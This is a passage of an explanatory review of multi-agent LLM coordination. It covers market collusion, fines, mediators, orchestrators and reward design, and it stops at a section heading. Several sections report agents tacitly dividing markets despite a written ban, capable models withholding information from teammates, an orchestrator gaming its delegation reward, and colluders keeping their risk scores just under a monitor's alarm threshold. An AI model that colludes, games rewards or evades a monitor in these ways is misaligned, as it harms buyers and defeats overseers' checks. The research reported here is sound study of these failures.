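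Selection doesn't always favour selfishness in larger populations. Huynh and colleagues ran a similar calculation with their five models and groups of six. When the whole population was a single group, copying favoured the model that contributed least, and at a risk of 90% the groups reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for a model chosen at random. In a population of 30 that formed random groups of six, copying favoured Gemini at medium and high risk, and Gemini's agents contributed almost exactly the fair share. Each game still had six agents, so this result is compatible with the failures that Willis and colleagues found when the games grew.

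The simulations assume that users care only about earnings and can see what others earn. Under those conditions, a cooperative instruction may not survive even if it works when everyone uses it. An outside rule can change which instruction earns more.

### A ban on collusion and a system of fines

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared a written rule with an enforced one in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and total output determines the price. The market is based on an experiment by Lin and colleagues (2024), who found that firms run by language models divided markets among themselves without exchanging messages.

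Two firms each make products A and B. The first can make A for $40 a unit and B for $50, while the second has the opposite costs. With the demand that Lin and colleagues used, the price of each product is $100 minus half the number of units on sale. At the Nash equilibrium, each firm makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other. Both products sell for about $63, and each firm earns about $1,444 a round. If each firm instead makes 60 units of its cheaper product and none of the other, the price rises to $70 and each earns $1,800. The firms can do this without exchanging messages.

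The researchers used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model played against a copy of itself and against each of the other two. Each of these six pairings played 15 times under each of three sets of rules, for 90 runs per set.

- **No rules.** The agents had instructions to maximize their firm's long-run profit.
- **Written prohibition.** The prompt also forbade firms to coordinate output, divide the market or restrict production. It warned that someone might monitor their decisions, but there were no penalties.
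- **Monitored fines.** A program checked each round for signs of collusion, such as one firm dominating a product, and imposed penalties under published rules.

In the third case, a firm first received a warning. If the signs persisted, it lost 35% of its profit for the round, then 75% and finally 100%, with a minimum fine of $200. The program could also suspend a firm from the market. Firms that returned to normal competition could earn credits that reduced their penalties.

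The collusion scale ran from 0 (none) to 4 (severe), based on how much each firm specialized in one product and how concentrated each product's market was, compared with the Nash equilibrium.

| | No rules | Written prohibition | Monitored fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

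The fines reduced the average score for every pairing. The prohibition had inconsistent effects.

| Pairing | No rules | Written prohibition | Monitored fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok with Grok | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| GPT with GPT | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Gemini with Gemini | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
| GPT with Gemini | 3.60 | 3.47 | 1.87 |
| Gemini with Grok | 3.13 | 3.20 | 1.93 |
| Grok with GPT | 2.93 | 2.73 | 1.60 |

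Two copies of GPT-5 Mini colluded more under the prohibition than without it, while two copies of Grok colluded less. Each cell had 15 runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Pairing different models didn't reliably prevent collusion.

The prohibition competed with the agent's main task, which was still to maximize profit, and the text of the ban repeated that aim. An agent could therefore pursue its main goal by dividing the market and would lose nothing by ignoring the rule. By contrast, the one sentence that Huynh and colleagues used to change behaviour clarified the goal itself. The weak result in the market also came from a prompt alone, so it doesn't show what would happen if a developer trained a model not to collude.

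### Why the fines worked

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain deterrence with the condition

pS ≥ Δπ.

Here Δπ is the extra profit a firm earns each round from collusion, p is the probability that the evidence leads to a sanction, and S is the expected loss if it does. As in the earlier prisoner's dilemma with an inspector, the average penalty, pS, has to match the gain.

In the example above, dividing the market raises a firm's profit from $1,444 to $1,800, so Δπ is about $356. A fine of 35% of the $1,800 is $630, which is enough to offset the gain if the chance of a fine is at least 56% each round. The required chance falls to 26% if the fine is 75% of the profit ($1,350), and to 20% if the fine is all of it.

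The gain is for a single round, so p must also be the chance of a sanction in that round. If the monitor needs several rounds to gather evidence, the firms keep their gains in the meantime. In runs with any enforcement, the first sanction took effect in about the fifth round on average, and the first step was a warning that cost nothing. The fines therefore gave firms a stronger reason to stop dividing the market than to avoid starting.

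The threat alone was not enough in most runs. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines and suspending firms 12 times. The institution changed the firms' payoffs from outside but left production decisions to them. It combined objective editing, through the fines, with a coordinator that watched the market and applied the rules. The experiment therefore compares a rule without consequences to one with consequences, not objective editing to coordination.

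Under the rules with fines, each firm also received a notice every round with its own status, the other firm's status and a recommendation to diversify its production. None of the three sets of rules included these notices without the fines, so the results don't show how much the fines themselves contributed. The monitor also penalized some of the same patterns that the researchers used to score collusion, so firms could have avoided those patterns without competing harder.

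A lower score doesn't necessarily mean lower prices. Lin and colleagues found that firms often settled at about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. If both firms do this with opposite products, the result counts as severe collusion under the formulas, even though 85 units of each product are then on sale at $57.50, below the competitive price of $63. Total profits were 16% lower with the fines than without rules, but the fines themselves may account for part of the drop. The experiment is strong evidence that the institution changed how firms divided the market, but weaker evidence that buyers benefited.

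### Repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts

Outside rules don't have to involve fines. CoopEval compares four other ways of making cooperation worthwhile for selfish agents. The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, with and without reasoning. They played every combination of opponents in four games:

- the prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as in the first section
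- a public-good game with three players
- a trust game, in which one player gains by investing only if the other shares the return
- the traveller's dilemma, in which two players each name a price from $2 to $5. Both receive the lower price, but the player who named it gets $2 more and the other gets $2 less.

Under repetition, the same players have an 80% chance of meeting again after each round, so they play five rounds on average. They can see the last three rounds, which lets them retaliate. The chance of meeting again is well above the 50% that the earlier calculation for the prisoner's dilemma required.

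With reputation, players get new partners each round and can see what those partners did before. A more detailed version also shows how the partners' earlier partners behaved. A mediator acts for the agents that delegate to it, as in the theory described earlier. A contract requires players to pay one another depending on what they do.

Suppose two agents in the prisoner's dilemma agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator must pay the cooperator 2. A lone defector then gets 3 − 2 = 1, and the cooperator gets 0 + 2 = 2. As with the fine in the first section, any payment above 1 makes cooperation the better choice, but here the money goes to the injured agent, and both agents have to accept the deal. With a contract, the agents change their own objectives and need an outsider only to enforce the agreement.

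Each agent proposed its own mediator or contract, the agents voted, and the winning proposal applied. The table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | All models equally common | After selection for payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | not calculated |
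| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

To simulate selection, the researchers started with equal numbers of each model and let those with above-average payoffs become more common over 1,000 steps. Without a mechanism, selection made the result even worse, because defectors earned more and the few agents that cooperated died out. With repetition, a mediator or contracts, the rules rewarded cooperation, and selection brought payoffs close to the level of full cooperation. This improvement came from replacing the models that handled the rules badly, so it doesn't show that any individual model learned to use them. The games also had only two or three players, whereas Willis and colleagues found the worst results in groups of 64.

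Theory alone wouldn't have predicted the ranking. Tewolde and colleagues prove that mediators and contracts can each support full cooperation in equilibrium, as can repetition and the detailed version of reputation if the game is likely enough to continue. Universal defection is also an equilibrium, and the theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium the agents will reach.

Reputation worked poorly partly because the models put little trust in partners with a good record. They cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record yet. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had just defected. For all models except Gemini, at least half of first moves in the public-good game and the traveller's dilemma were uncooperative, so many agents soon had a bad record. Showing the records of earlier partners, which in theory helps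 agents tell justified retaliation from selfishness, made the results slightly worse.

The difference between mediators and contracts came mainly from the weaker models. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate even after the group had chosen a mediator. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as its best option but picked an action at random to "stay unpredictable". Agents accepted winning contracts more reliably. After selection reduced the share of the weaker models, mediators and contracts performed equally well.

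The agents often proposed good contracts, but not always. In the public-good game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the other agents did. In the trust game, every model except Claude proposed good contracts only 50% to 67% of the time. One good proposal was often enough, because the agents could vote for it.

Contracts can also divide the gains unevenly. Before selection, the Gemini version without reasoning had an average payoff of 1.14, more than it would have received if everyone had cooperated, because other agents paid it. Claude averaged 0.56 and was sometimes too generous. The group's average can therefore be close to 1 even when there are large transfers between its members.

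Each combination of models played only three times, so the averages across games are more reliable than any single result. Because CoopEval gave every agent the same selfish goal, it shows that outside rules can work without cooperative instructions, but not whether combining the two would work better.

### Changing what agents share

A coordinator can also change how agents exchange information, without changing their payoffs or controlling their decisions. Chopra, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Ripple Effect Protocol* with agents that normally share their decisions and reasons. Under the protocol, each agent also reports how its decision would change if conditions changed. For example, a firm might report that it is ordering 120 units and would order 15 more if demand rose by 10%.

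In the supply-chain game, a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a manufacturer each see only their own stock and the orders from their immediate customer. If demand rises, each firm orders a little extra to be safe, and its supplier mistakes the extra for real demand. Small changes in retail demand can then cause large swings in the orders that reach the manufacturer.

The researchers doubled customer demand in the fourth round. With ordinary messages, orders took more than ten rounds to settle, and the total cost was $7,300. With the protocol, they settled within three or four rounds, and the cost fell by 42% to $4,251. When agents expressed the same information only as numbers, the cost was $4,680, so the explanations in words seem to have helped a little.

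*Intelligence is in the Interaction* (Chopra, 2026) gives a cost of $2,619 for a central controller with full information. If that benchmark applies to the same set-up, the protocol closed about two-thirds of the cost gap between ordinary messages and central control. The firms have little reason to mislead one another here because they all benefit from steadier orders.

The fishing game is a harder test, because each company gains by catching more while the others hold back. In a run with six companies and 35 rounds, both groups overfished at the start and drove the stock from about 2,500 to below 200 before they diverged.

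| | Ordinary messages | Ripple Effect Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Stock after recovery | 29 | 701 |
| Total catch | 3,454 | 4,480 |
| Total profit | $25,324 | $44,100 |

With ordinary messages, some companies cut back while others increased their fishing, and the stock never recovered. With the protocol, the companies tended to cut back at the same time. They later overfished again, but the stock recovered again. Chopra argues that the protocol mainly improved the companies' timing, since their goals were the same in both groups. The 2025 paper reports a weaker result for twelve companies over eight seasons. The protocol kept the stock above a danger level for two seasons longer, but the stock still declined in the end.

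The protocol left the agents and their incentives unchanged. It changed the wording of messages and also combined the agents' reports into shared figures, such as a target inventory or a sustainable fishing quota, which then guided the next decision. A suggested quota could help even if agents ignored everything else in the messages, and the tests don't separate the effect of the shared figures from that of the other changes to the messages.

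The protocol's designers ran all of these tests themselves. The 2025 paper reports only three to five trials of each set-up, all using Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024. The designers also assumed that no agent would lie. For example, a company can promise to fish less if others do, then send out its whole fleet, and the protocol would not make it pay for the difference.

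## What does an orchestrator add to a team that shares a goal?

When several agents work for the same person on the same task, they have no selfish objectives for the designer to change. But the team still has to settle which agent does what, what each one knows and who checks the result. In teams of language-model agents, this is the job of an orchestrator, a program or language model that divides a task among agents and collects their results. In controlled tests, adding an orchestrator raised the success rate by 81% on financial research but halved it on a planning task.

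### Splitting, assigning, checking and merging

Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delegation*, give the example of a request for the release years of five books. A single agent searches for each book in turn, and every page it reads stays in its context, the text the model takes into account at each step. Long contexts cost more to process and can make a model less accurate.

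An orchestrator splits the request into five questions and assigns each one to a subagent, often another copy of the same model with an empty context. It checks the answers, asks again if one looks wrong, and merges them into one reply. The subagents can work at the same time, and none has to read pages about the other books.

A drawback of using an orchestrator is that each subagent knows only what the orchestrator wrote to it, and the orchestrator knows only what the subagents report back. This matters most when parts of the task depend on one another. If one agent books flights and another books hotels, each may make a reasonable choice, but together they may overspend. *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (2026) points out that failing to combine what the agents know separately can invalidate the whole plan.

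### Failures in teams with one goal

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) analyzes more than 1,600 traces, or full records of runs, from seven frameworks for building teams of agents. Depending on the framework, the teams failed on 41% to 86.7% of their tasks. The tasks were benchmark problems in coding, mathematics and general assistance, so these rates don't measure how often such systems fail in commercial use. The paper sorts the failures into 14 modes.

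| Category | Share of failures | Modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating finished steps (15.7%), not knowing when to stop (12.4%), ignoring the task's requirements (11.8%), losing the conversation history (2.8%), stepping outside the assigned role (1.5%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), withholding information (0.9%) |
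| Checking | 23.5% | Checking wrongly (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

An agent working alone can also repeat a finished step or act against its own reasoning, and those two modes make up 29% of the total. The figures therefore don't prove that poor coordination causes most failures, although people often cite them as proof. The taxonomy describes only how teams fail, so it can't show how many of the same tasks a single agent would have completed.

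Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two coding models working together did worse than one alone. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, agents were told to maximize the group's revenue and could help one another without losing anything. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Several capable models withheld information even though they gained nothing by it.

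Explicit protocols roughly doubled the results of models that lacked the competence to cooperate, while small rewards for sharing helped models that could cooperate but didn't. A shared goal in the prompt therefore doesn't guarantee that agents will act on it, and some teams may need a change to their objectives as well as a coordinator.

### When a team beats a single agent

The largest controlled comparison is by Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. Its current version covers 260 configurations, which combine nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with six benchmarks and five architectures:

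- **Single agent.** One model does everything.
- **Independent.** Three agents work alone, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them.
- **Centralized.** An orchestrator directs three subagents for up to five rounds and checks their work.
- **Decentralized.** Three agents debate for three rounds.
- **Hybrid.** An orchestrator directs the agents, which can also talk to one another.

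All five had the same tools and task prompts. The table shows the relative change in success rate from the single agent to each of two of the team architectures.

| Task | Single agent's success rate | Independent agents | Team with orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial research | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
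| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

The financial questions split into parts that subagents can research independently. One can read company filings while another follows the news and a third looks at operations. A single agent working through the same sources one after another covered less ground.

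In the Minecraft task, each step depends on the one before. A single agent made a wall from diorite, a type of stone, in three steps. It looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. The orchestrator assigned looking up the recipe to one subagent, checking the inventory to a second and crafting to a third. The first two jobs were unnecessary because the recipe took only an instant to look up and every agent could already see the inventory, so the team spent its effort on messages about the task.

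The average change across all tasks and team architectures was −0.3%, so choosing the right tasks for a team matters much more than having one.

Kim and colleagues describe the computing budgets as matched, at an average of 4,800 tokens (the pieces of words that language models read and write) per attempt. But the single agent could take at most 10 steps, while the three subagents under an orchestrator could take up to 45 between them. Teams with an orchestrator took 27.7 turns on average, and single agents took 7.2. The limits thus seem to have favoured the teams. If so, the teams' losses are stronger evidence against adding an orchestrator, but it is harder to tell whether the orchestrator or the extra steps produced their gain in financial research.

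### What error amplification measures

According to the study's best-known figures, independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, teams that debate 7.8 times, hybrid teams 5.1 times, and teams with a central check 4.4 times. These figures can't be multiples of the task failure rate, because single agents already failed on 53.4% of the tasks and no team could fail 17 times as often.

Kim and colleagues use two measures. The task-level measure is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. Calculated from the average success rates, it is 63.0 / 53.4 = 1.18 for independent agents and 53.7 / 53.4 = 1.01 for teams with an orchestrator. The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 come from a trace-level measure, which uses the text of each run to estimate how much extra work the agents' coordination failures caused. If three agents pass along a mistake and build on it, this measure can rise a lot even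 though only one answer is wrong.

The study also uses a single trace-level figure for each architecture across all six benchmarks, so the figure can't show on which tasks errors spread most. In the study's statistical model, it had no significant effect of its own on success.

The records show that a central check catches omissions and contradictions. Single agents left out necessary facts in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases, compared with 8.3% for teams with an orchestrator. Contradiction rates were 12.3% to 18.7% for single agents and 9.1% for these teams. However, the teams also had a new kind of error in 1.8% of cases, such as a misread message or two agents taking the same job. In the hybrid, where agents answered to both an orchestrator and one another, this rose to 12.4%.

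The independent agents had only a weak form of teamwork, because the final step just joined their outputs. A program that took a vote or an average of those outputs would also have caught some errors, without an orchestrator.

### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues conclude that adding agents tends not to improve results once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. A strong agent leaves few failures for a team to fix, but the coordination overhead stays the same.

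The threshold comes from an equation fitted to all 260 results. Apart from a small bonus for duplicated work, the effect of a larger team in this equation is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236z,

where z is how far the single agent's success rate lies above the average, in standard deviations. The effect is zero at z = 0.17, which the researchers translate into about 45%.

This break-even point is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so even if the 0.236 were exact, the break-even point could lie anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it. The 0.236 is also uncertain, because its p-value rises from 0.004 to 0.105 once the analysis accounts for the results coming from only six benchmarks. The single agent's success rate remains a significant predictor (p = 0.004), but that coefficient only means that all the systems do better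 on tasks that single agents do well.

The threshold has better support from a more direct check on the two benchmarks for software bugs and command-line tasks. It correctly predicted whether a team would help for 94% of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, though each result rests on only 20 tasks. The threshold works better as a warning against adding a team than as a reason to add one, because single agents scored well below 45% on the command-line tasks and an orchestrator still made the results worse.

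The full equation explains 37% of the variation in results not used to fit it, or 41% with a different measure of the models' ability. A simpler version that uses only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36%. Detailed measurements of how teams coordinate therefore barely helped predict success rates.

The equation is better at ranking, and it identified the best of the five architectures for 87% of held-out configurations. But when the researchers tried it on web research with three newer models, it ranked the hybrid first every time, and the hybrid was never the best. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), describes the threshold as a practical rule for choosing an architecture, not a universal principle.

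### What gets lost in delegation

If teams do best on tasks that split into independent parts, they should do well at looking up unrelated facts. Stojanovska and colleagues tested this in November 2026 with four models. Each request was for several separate facts: the publication years of books, the ages of Nobel laureates, countries' growth rates or the launch years of products. Some facts were older than the models' training data, and others were too recent to appear in it.

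| Set-up | Older facts correct | Recent facts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Model without web access | 53% | 1% |
| Single agent with web search | 77% | 75% |
| Orchestrator that may delegate | 74% | 64% |
| Orchestrator that must delegate | 77% | 66% |

Teams whose orchestrator had to delegate could run twice as many searches in total as a single agent, but they did worse in 21 of 32 combinations of model, topic and period, and better in 10. The largest drop was for GPT-5 on recent growth rates, from 89% with a single agent to 35% with required delegation.

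The researchers traced the losses to the messages between orchestrators and subagents. One orchestrator, which had to find the release year of the book *The Calamity Club*, assumed the title was a film and told its subagent to look for one. Another told its subagent to use the World Bank's website, which blocks automated visitors. The subagent never mentioned the block, so the orchestrator kept sending requests that failed the same way.

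Orchestrators also overruled correct answers. One subagent found that *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016, but the orchestrator remembered 2022 and rejected the answer. This helps explain why accuracy fell more on recent facts. The orchestrator knows least about them, yet it writes the questions and judges the answers.

Telling subagents to report failed searches, or forbidding repeated questions, helped only a little. The single agents were already right about three-quarters of the time, so the result fits the 45% threshold. It also shows that a task that divides perfectly can still be a poor choice for a team.

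### Coordination or extra information?

Comparisons like these can also overstate the benefits of teams. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, discuss Ao and colleagues' objection that a team may do better than a single agent because it makes more searches or reads more text, and so has more information. It is impossible to tell from the results alone whether the improvement came from the extra information or from better coordination.

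An ideal decision-maker that had everything its subagents had read would never benefit from delegating to them, because it could write their summaries itself or ignore them. Real models benefit because they read long texts imperfectly and take one step at a time. A fair test of delegation therefore has to provide the same sources with and without subagents.

Some of the best results for orchestrators may partly reflect extra computation. In *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), Anthropic reported that a lead agent with subagents beat a single agent by 90% on an internal research test, and that the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in results on a web-research benchmark. Extra computation could also explain Kim and colleagues' gain in financial research, since three subagents with 45 steps can open more filings than one agent with 10.

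Nechepurenko and Shuvalov held information fixed. They asked one model, Claude Opus 4.6, to estimate the probability of each of 100 prediction-market events that were settled after its training data ended. Every arrangement had the same tools and basic prompt, and none could search the web. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. A forecast of 70% for an event that happens scores 0.09.

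| Arrangement | Brier score | Tokens per question | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research, analysis and forecast in sequence | 0.153 | 55,253 | $0.36 |
| Three independent forecasts, averaged | 0.159 | 15,362 | $0.10 |
| Orchestrator with three specialists | 0.162 | 49,215 | $0.31 |
| Debate | 0.170 | 36,015 | $0.23 |
| Revision until the agents agree | 0.181 | 15,113 | $0.10 |
| Market price | 0.152 | | |

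None of the ten pairwise differences was statistically significant. The usual correction for ten comparisons requires a p-value below 0.005, and the lowest was 0.075. The gap between the orchestrator and the plain average was so small that confirming it would take more than a million questions. The comparisons with the agents that revised until they agreed were the closest to significance, and about 500 questions might be enough to show whether those differences are real.

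The orchestrator thus cost three times as much as averaging three forecasts and showed no measurable benefit. But the experiment had no single-agent baseline, and switching off web search removed the work that subagents are most useful for. Dividing up the thinking about a fixed set of facts gained little with this model, but the experiment didn't test whether an orchestrator is a good way to gather more facts.

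### Many small orchestrators

Central control can also be a bottleneck, because every change of plan has to pass through one model. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) proposed an alternative in October, in *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems*. An agent that needs help opens a "commitment" with another agent, stating the result it wants and how it will check that result. The recipient can negotiate or refuse. If the recipient accepts, it has to do the work and report problems, while the first agent has to monitor the work, check the outcome and find a replacement if necessary. Recipients can delegate in turn, so each agent orchestrates the work it delegates.

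The researchers divided a set of software tools among the agents so that none could finish a task alone. On one benchmark of such tasks, the method scored 72.8 with GPT-5.4, while AgentVerse, the best framework with a central or predefined structure, scored 66.5. With the much smaller Qwen3-4B, the scores were 63.0 and 44.3. On mathematics and coding problems that need no teamwork, the method with GPT-5.4 matched the best alternatives or scored slightly below them.

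The main difference was in recovery from failures. When a tool returned an error, AgentVerse's agents changed what they were doing 96% of the time, but only 41% of those changes solved the problem. With commitments, the figures were 99% and 67%.

This result is limited evidence about central control because the central frameworks come from papers published in 2024, and a newer orchestrator might do better. The method also gives the task to all the agents at the start. When only the most relevant agent received it, the score fell from 72.8 to 61.5, below AgentVerse's score. Much of the method's advantage therefore depends on which agents receive the task, so the systems differ in information as well as in control.

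### What coordination costs

Using an orchestrator in the forecasting study took about 49,000 tokens, or $0.31, per question. Most of those tokens were text that the agents read, such as instructions, market data and one another's work. Kim and colleagues found that teams with an orchestrator used 3.1 times as many tokens per success as single agents, and hybrid teams used 5 times as many. Anthropic reported in 2025 that single agents used about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and teams used about 15 times as many.

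Some of the tokens that agents read under an orchestrator are repeats. *Token Coherence* (Parakhin, 2026) considers five agents that share a planning document of 8,192 tokens for 50 steps. If the orchestrator sends the whole document to every agent at every step, the agents read 5 · 50 · 8,192, or about 2 million tokens, most of which they have seen before.

Processors with several cores have a similar problem with shared memory, and Parakhin borrows their solution. When the document changes, the orchestrator tells the agents that their copy is out of date, and each fetches a new one only when it needs it. With n agents, S steps and W changes to the document, this saves at least a share

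1 − (n + W)/S

of the tokens. Five changes in the example would save at least 80%. In simulations with four agents, the saving was 95% when the document changed at one step in 20, and 84% when it changed at every other step. The simulations counted tokens and didn't test the quality of the agents' work. The method also requires agents that can look up a document when they need it, because a model has to process everything in its prompt at every step.

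### Training the orchestrator

The orchestrators discussed so far followed instructions, and many of their mistakes were poor decisions about when and how to delegate. A designer can also use reinforcement learning to train an orchestrator to make these decisions. This applies objective editing to the coordinator, as with the mediator that learned to attract clients. In *Multi-Agent Collaboration via Evolving Orchestration*, Dang and colleagues (2025) trained an orchestrator to choose which agent acts next, rewarding correct answers and penalizing the computation used to reach them.

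The Chinese company Moonshot used the approach on a larger scale for its "agent swarm", in which one model can direct up to 100 subagents. According to its technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026), it trained only the orchestrator and left the subagents unchanged. A right answer doesn't show that every subagent did well, and a wrong one doesn't show that they all did badly, so training everyone on the final result would have rewarded some bad work and penalized some good work. The orchestrator's reward is

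r = r_perf + λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish.

- r_perf measures how well the team completed the whole task.
- r_parallel rewards the orchestrator for starting subagents.
- r_finish rewards it for the share of subtasks that the subagents complete.

The r_parallel term rewards the orchestrator for starting subagents, which is meant to prevent what Moonshot calls serial collapse. An untrained orchestrator delegates badly, so it often gets more reward at first by doing all the work itself. It may then stop delegating before it learns to delegate well. But the reward for starting subagents can lead to "spurious parallelism", in which the orchestrator starts many of them without dividing the task usefully.

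The r_finish term reduces the reward for that trick, because subagents with senseless assignments often fail to complete them. An orchestrator could still hand out trivial jobs that are sure to succeed. Moonshot therefore lowered λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so that by the end the reward depended only on the result of the whole task. Unlike potential-based shaping, the two extra terms change which behaviour earns the most reward while their weights are above zero. Lowering the weights to zero removes that distortion from the reward, but habits formed earlier could persist.

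Moonshot also limited the length of each run, counting the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest subagent at each stage. If the orchestrator takes one step and three subagents take 10, 8 and 12, the stage counts as 13 steps. If one subagent did all 30, it would count as 31. The limit therefore favours adding subagents only when this shortens the longest job.

On BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web research, Moonshot's model scored 60.6% alone and 78.4% as a swarm. On a test of collecting many facts, its score rose from 72.7% to 79.0%, and the swarm reached a given quality up to 4.5 times faster. Kim and colleagues' untrained orchestrators gained only 0.2% on a version of BrowseComp with a fixed set of documents, so training the orchestrator may have made a large difference. But a swarm can also run many more searches than a single agent, and Moonshot's comparison doesn't separate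 the benefit of reading more from that of better delegation.

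## What happens when agents differ, change or game the fix?

Most of the fixes so far had to handle only agents their designers had planned for. Outside a test, unfamiliar agents join, and some agents satisfy a rule without serving its purpose. The coordinator can make mistakes, and charging for an act can change how people think about it. These problems harm both kinds of fix, but in different ways that call for different repairs.

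### Newcomers

Suppose a designer trains agents to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma whatever the other agent does. When one of them meets an ordinary defector, it gets 0 and the defector gets 3. The mediator described earlier protects its clients by defecting against anyone who hasn't delegated to it, so a client and a defector each get 1.

Now suppose that 20% of a large population are defectors and that pairs meet at random. These are the average payoffs:

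| What the other 80% do | Their payoff | Defectors' payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Delegate to the mediator | 1.8 | 1.0 |

Defectors, however rare, earn exactly 1 more than the trained cooperators, so defection would spread if users copied whoever earned most. The mediator's clients earn more than defectors as long as clients sometimes meet each other.

A fine for defecting avoids this weakness if it applies to everyone, because newcomers who defect pay it too. But it works only on agents that care about the money, and even a carefully designed road toll can do harm when drivers differ in how sensitive they are to price.

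Some coordinators also depend on newcomers knowing the rules. Suppose everyone at the doorway follows the rule "northbound traffic goes first" except a newcomer that always goes. The newcomer gets through when heading north but blocks the door when heading south. If both directions are equally likely, it averages 1 and the agents it meets average 0.5. Both would average 1.5 if the newcomer learned the rule, so it has a reason to change, unlike a defector among trained cooperators.

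A few edited agents might still influence the rest. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, using a public-good game with groups of ten. Each agent started with 10 tokens and chose what share to contribute in each of ten rounds. The game tripled the contributions and divided them equally, so each token returned only 0.3 to its contributor. In some groups, one or two members were simple programs that always contributed everything. The other agents used GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3.

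The fixed cooperators were easy to exploit. If nobody else contributed in the first round, a lone fixed cooperator would finish the round with 3 tokens, while every other agent would have 13.

Without fixed cooperators, agents typically contributed about 55% of their tokens at first, and contributions then fell by about 3 percentage points a round. One fixed cooperator roughly stopped the decline, and with two, contributions rose by about 1 point a round. Showing agents what each of the others had contributed, instead of only the average, slowed the decline about as much as one fixed cooperator did.

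Each agent also predicted the others' average contribution. In groups with fixed cooperators, the agents' own contributions fell further below these predictions, which Hu and colleagues call strategic free-riding.

The effect mostly disappeared when the agents played a new one-shot game with nine "strangers". The number of fixed cooperators they had played with earlier made no significant difference overall, and the best predictor of an agent's contribution was the model it used. DeepSeek gave about 4 of its 10 tokens, Gemini gave much more and GPT-4.1 gave very little. GPT-4.1 gave more only if it had played with two fixed cooperators while everyone's contributions were visible.

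This was a demanding test, because agents kept only a summary of their earlier beliefs and a selfish agent has no reason to contribute in a one-shot game. Still, the result suggests that a designer who relies on fixed cooperators has to keep them in the group and keep covering their losses.

### Gaming a measure or a threshold

An edited reward can fail if agents score higher on it without helping the group. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that this can happen even when one organisation controls every agent.

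They also describe an imaginary retailer whose agents each do their own job but fail collectively. One agent forecasts a 300% jump in demand for old games consoles. A second orders stock, assuming prices will stay the same, while a third raises prices by 250% to profit from the expected demand. Customers stop buying just as the stock arrives. The retailer could reward the ordering and pricing agents for total profit, which is objective editing, or use a coordinator that makes them agree on a price before either acts.

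Colluding agents can also game a monitor by keeping their risk score below its alarm threshold. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) describes a monitor that raises an alarm when a group's score passes a threshold, which the designer sets to limit the share of honest groups that trigger false alarms. Suppose honest groups' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and the designer accepts false alarms for 5% of them. The threshold is then 9.5, and colluders who keep their score at 9 never trigger it. A threshold of 8.5 would catch them but would also flag 15% of honest groups.

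Charges can have thresholds too. New York drivers who arrive just before the peak price begins do little harm, because this moves traffic out of the busy hours. But if a fine starts at a certain level of harm, agents can do almost that much harm for free. A charge that rises gradually from the first unit of harm prevents this.

### False reports to a coordinator

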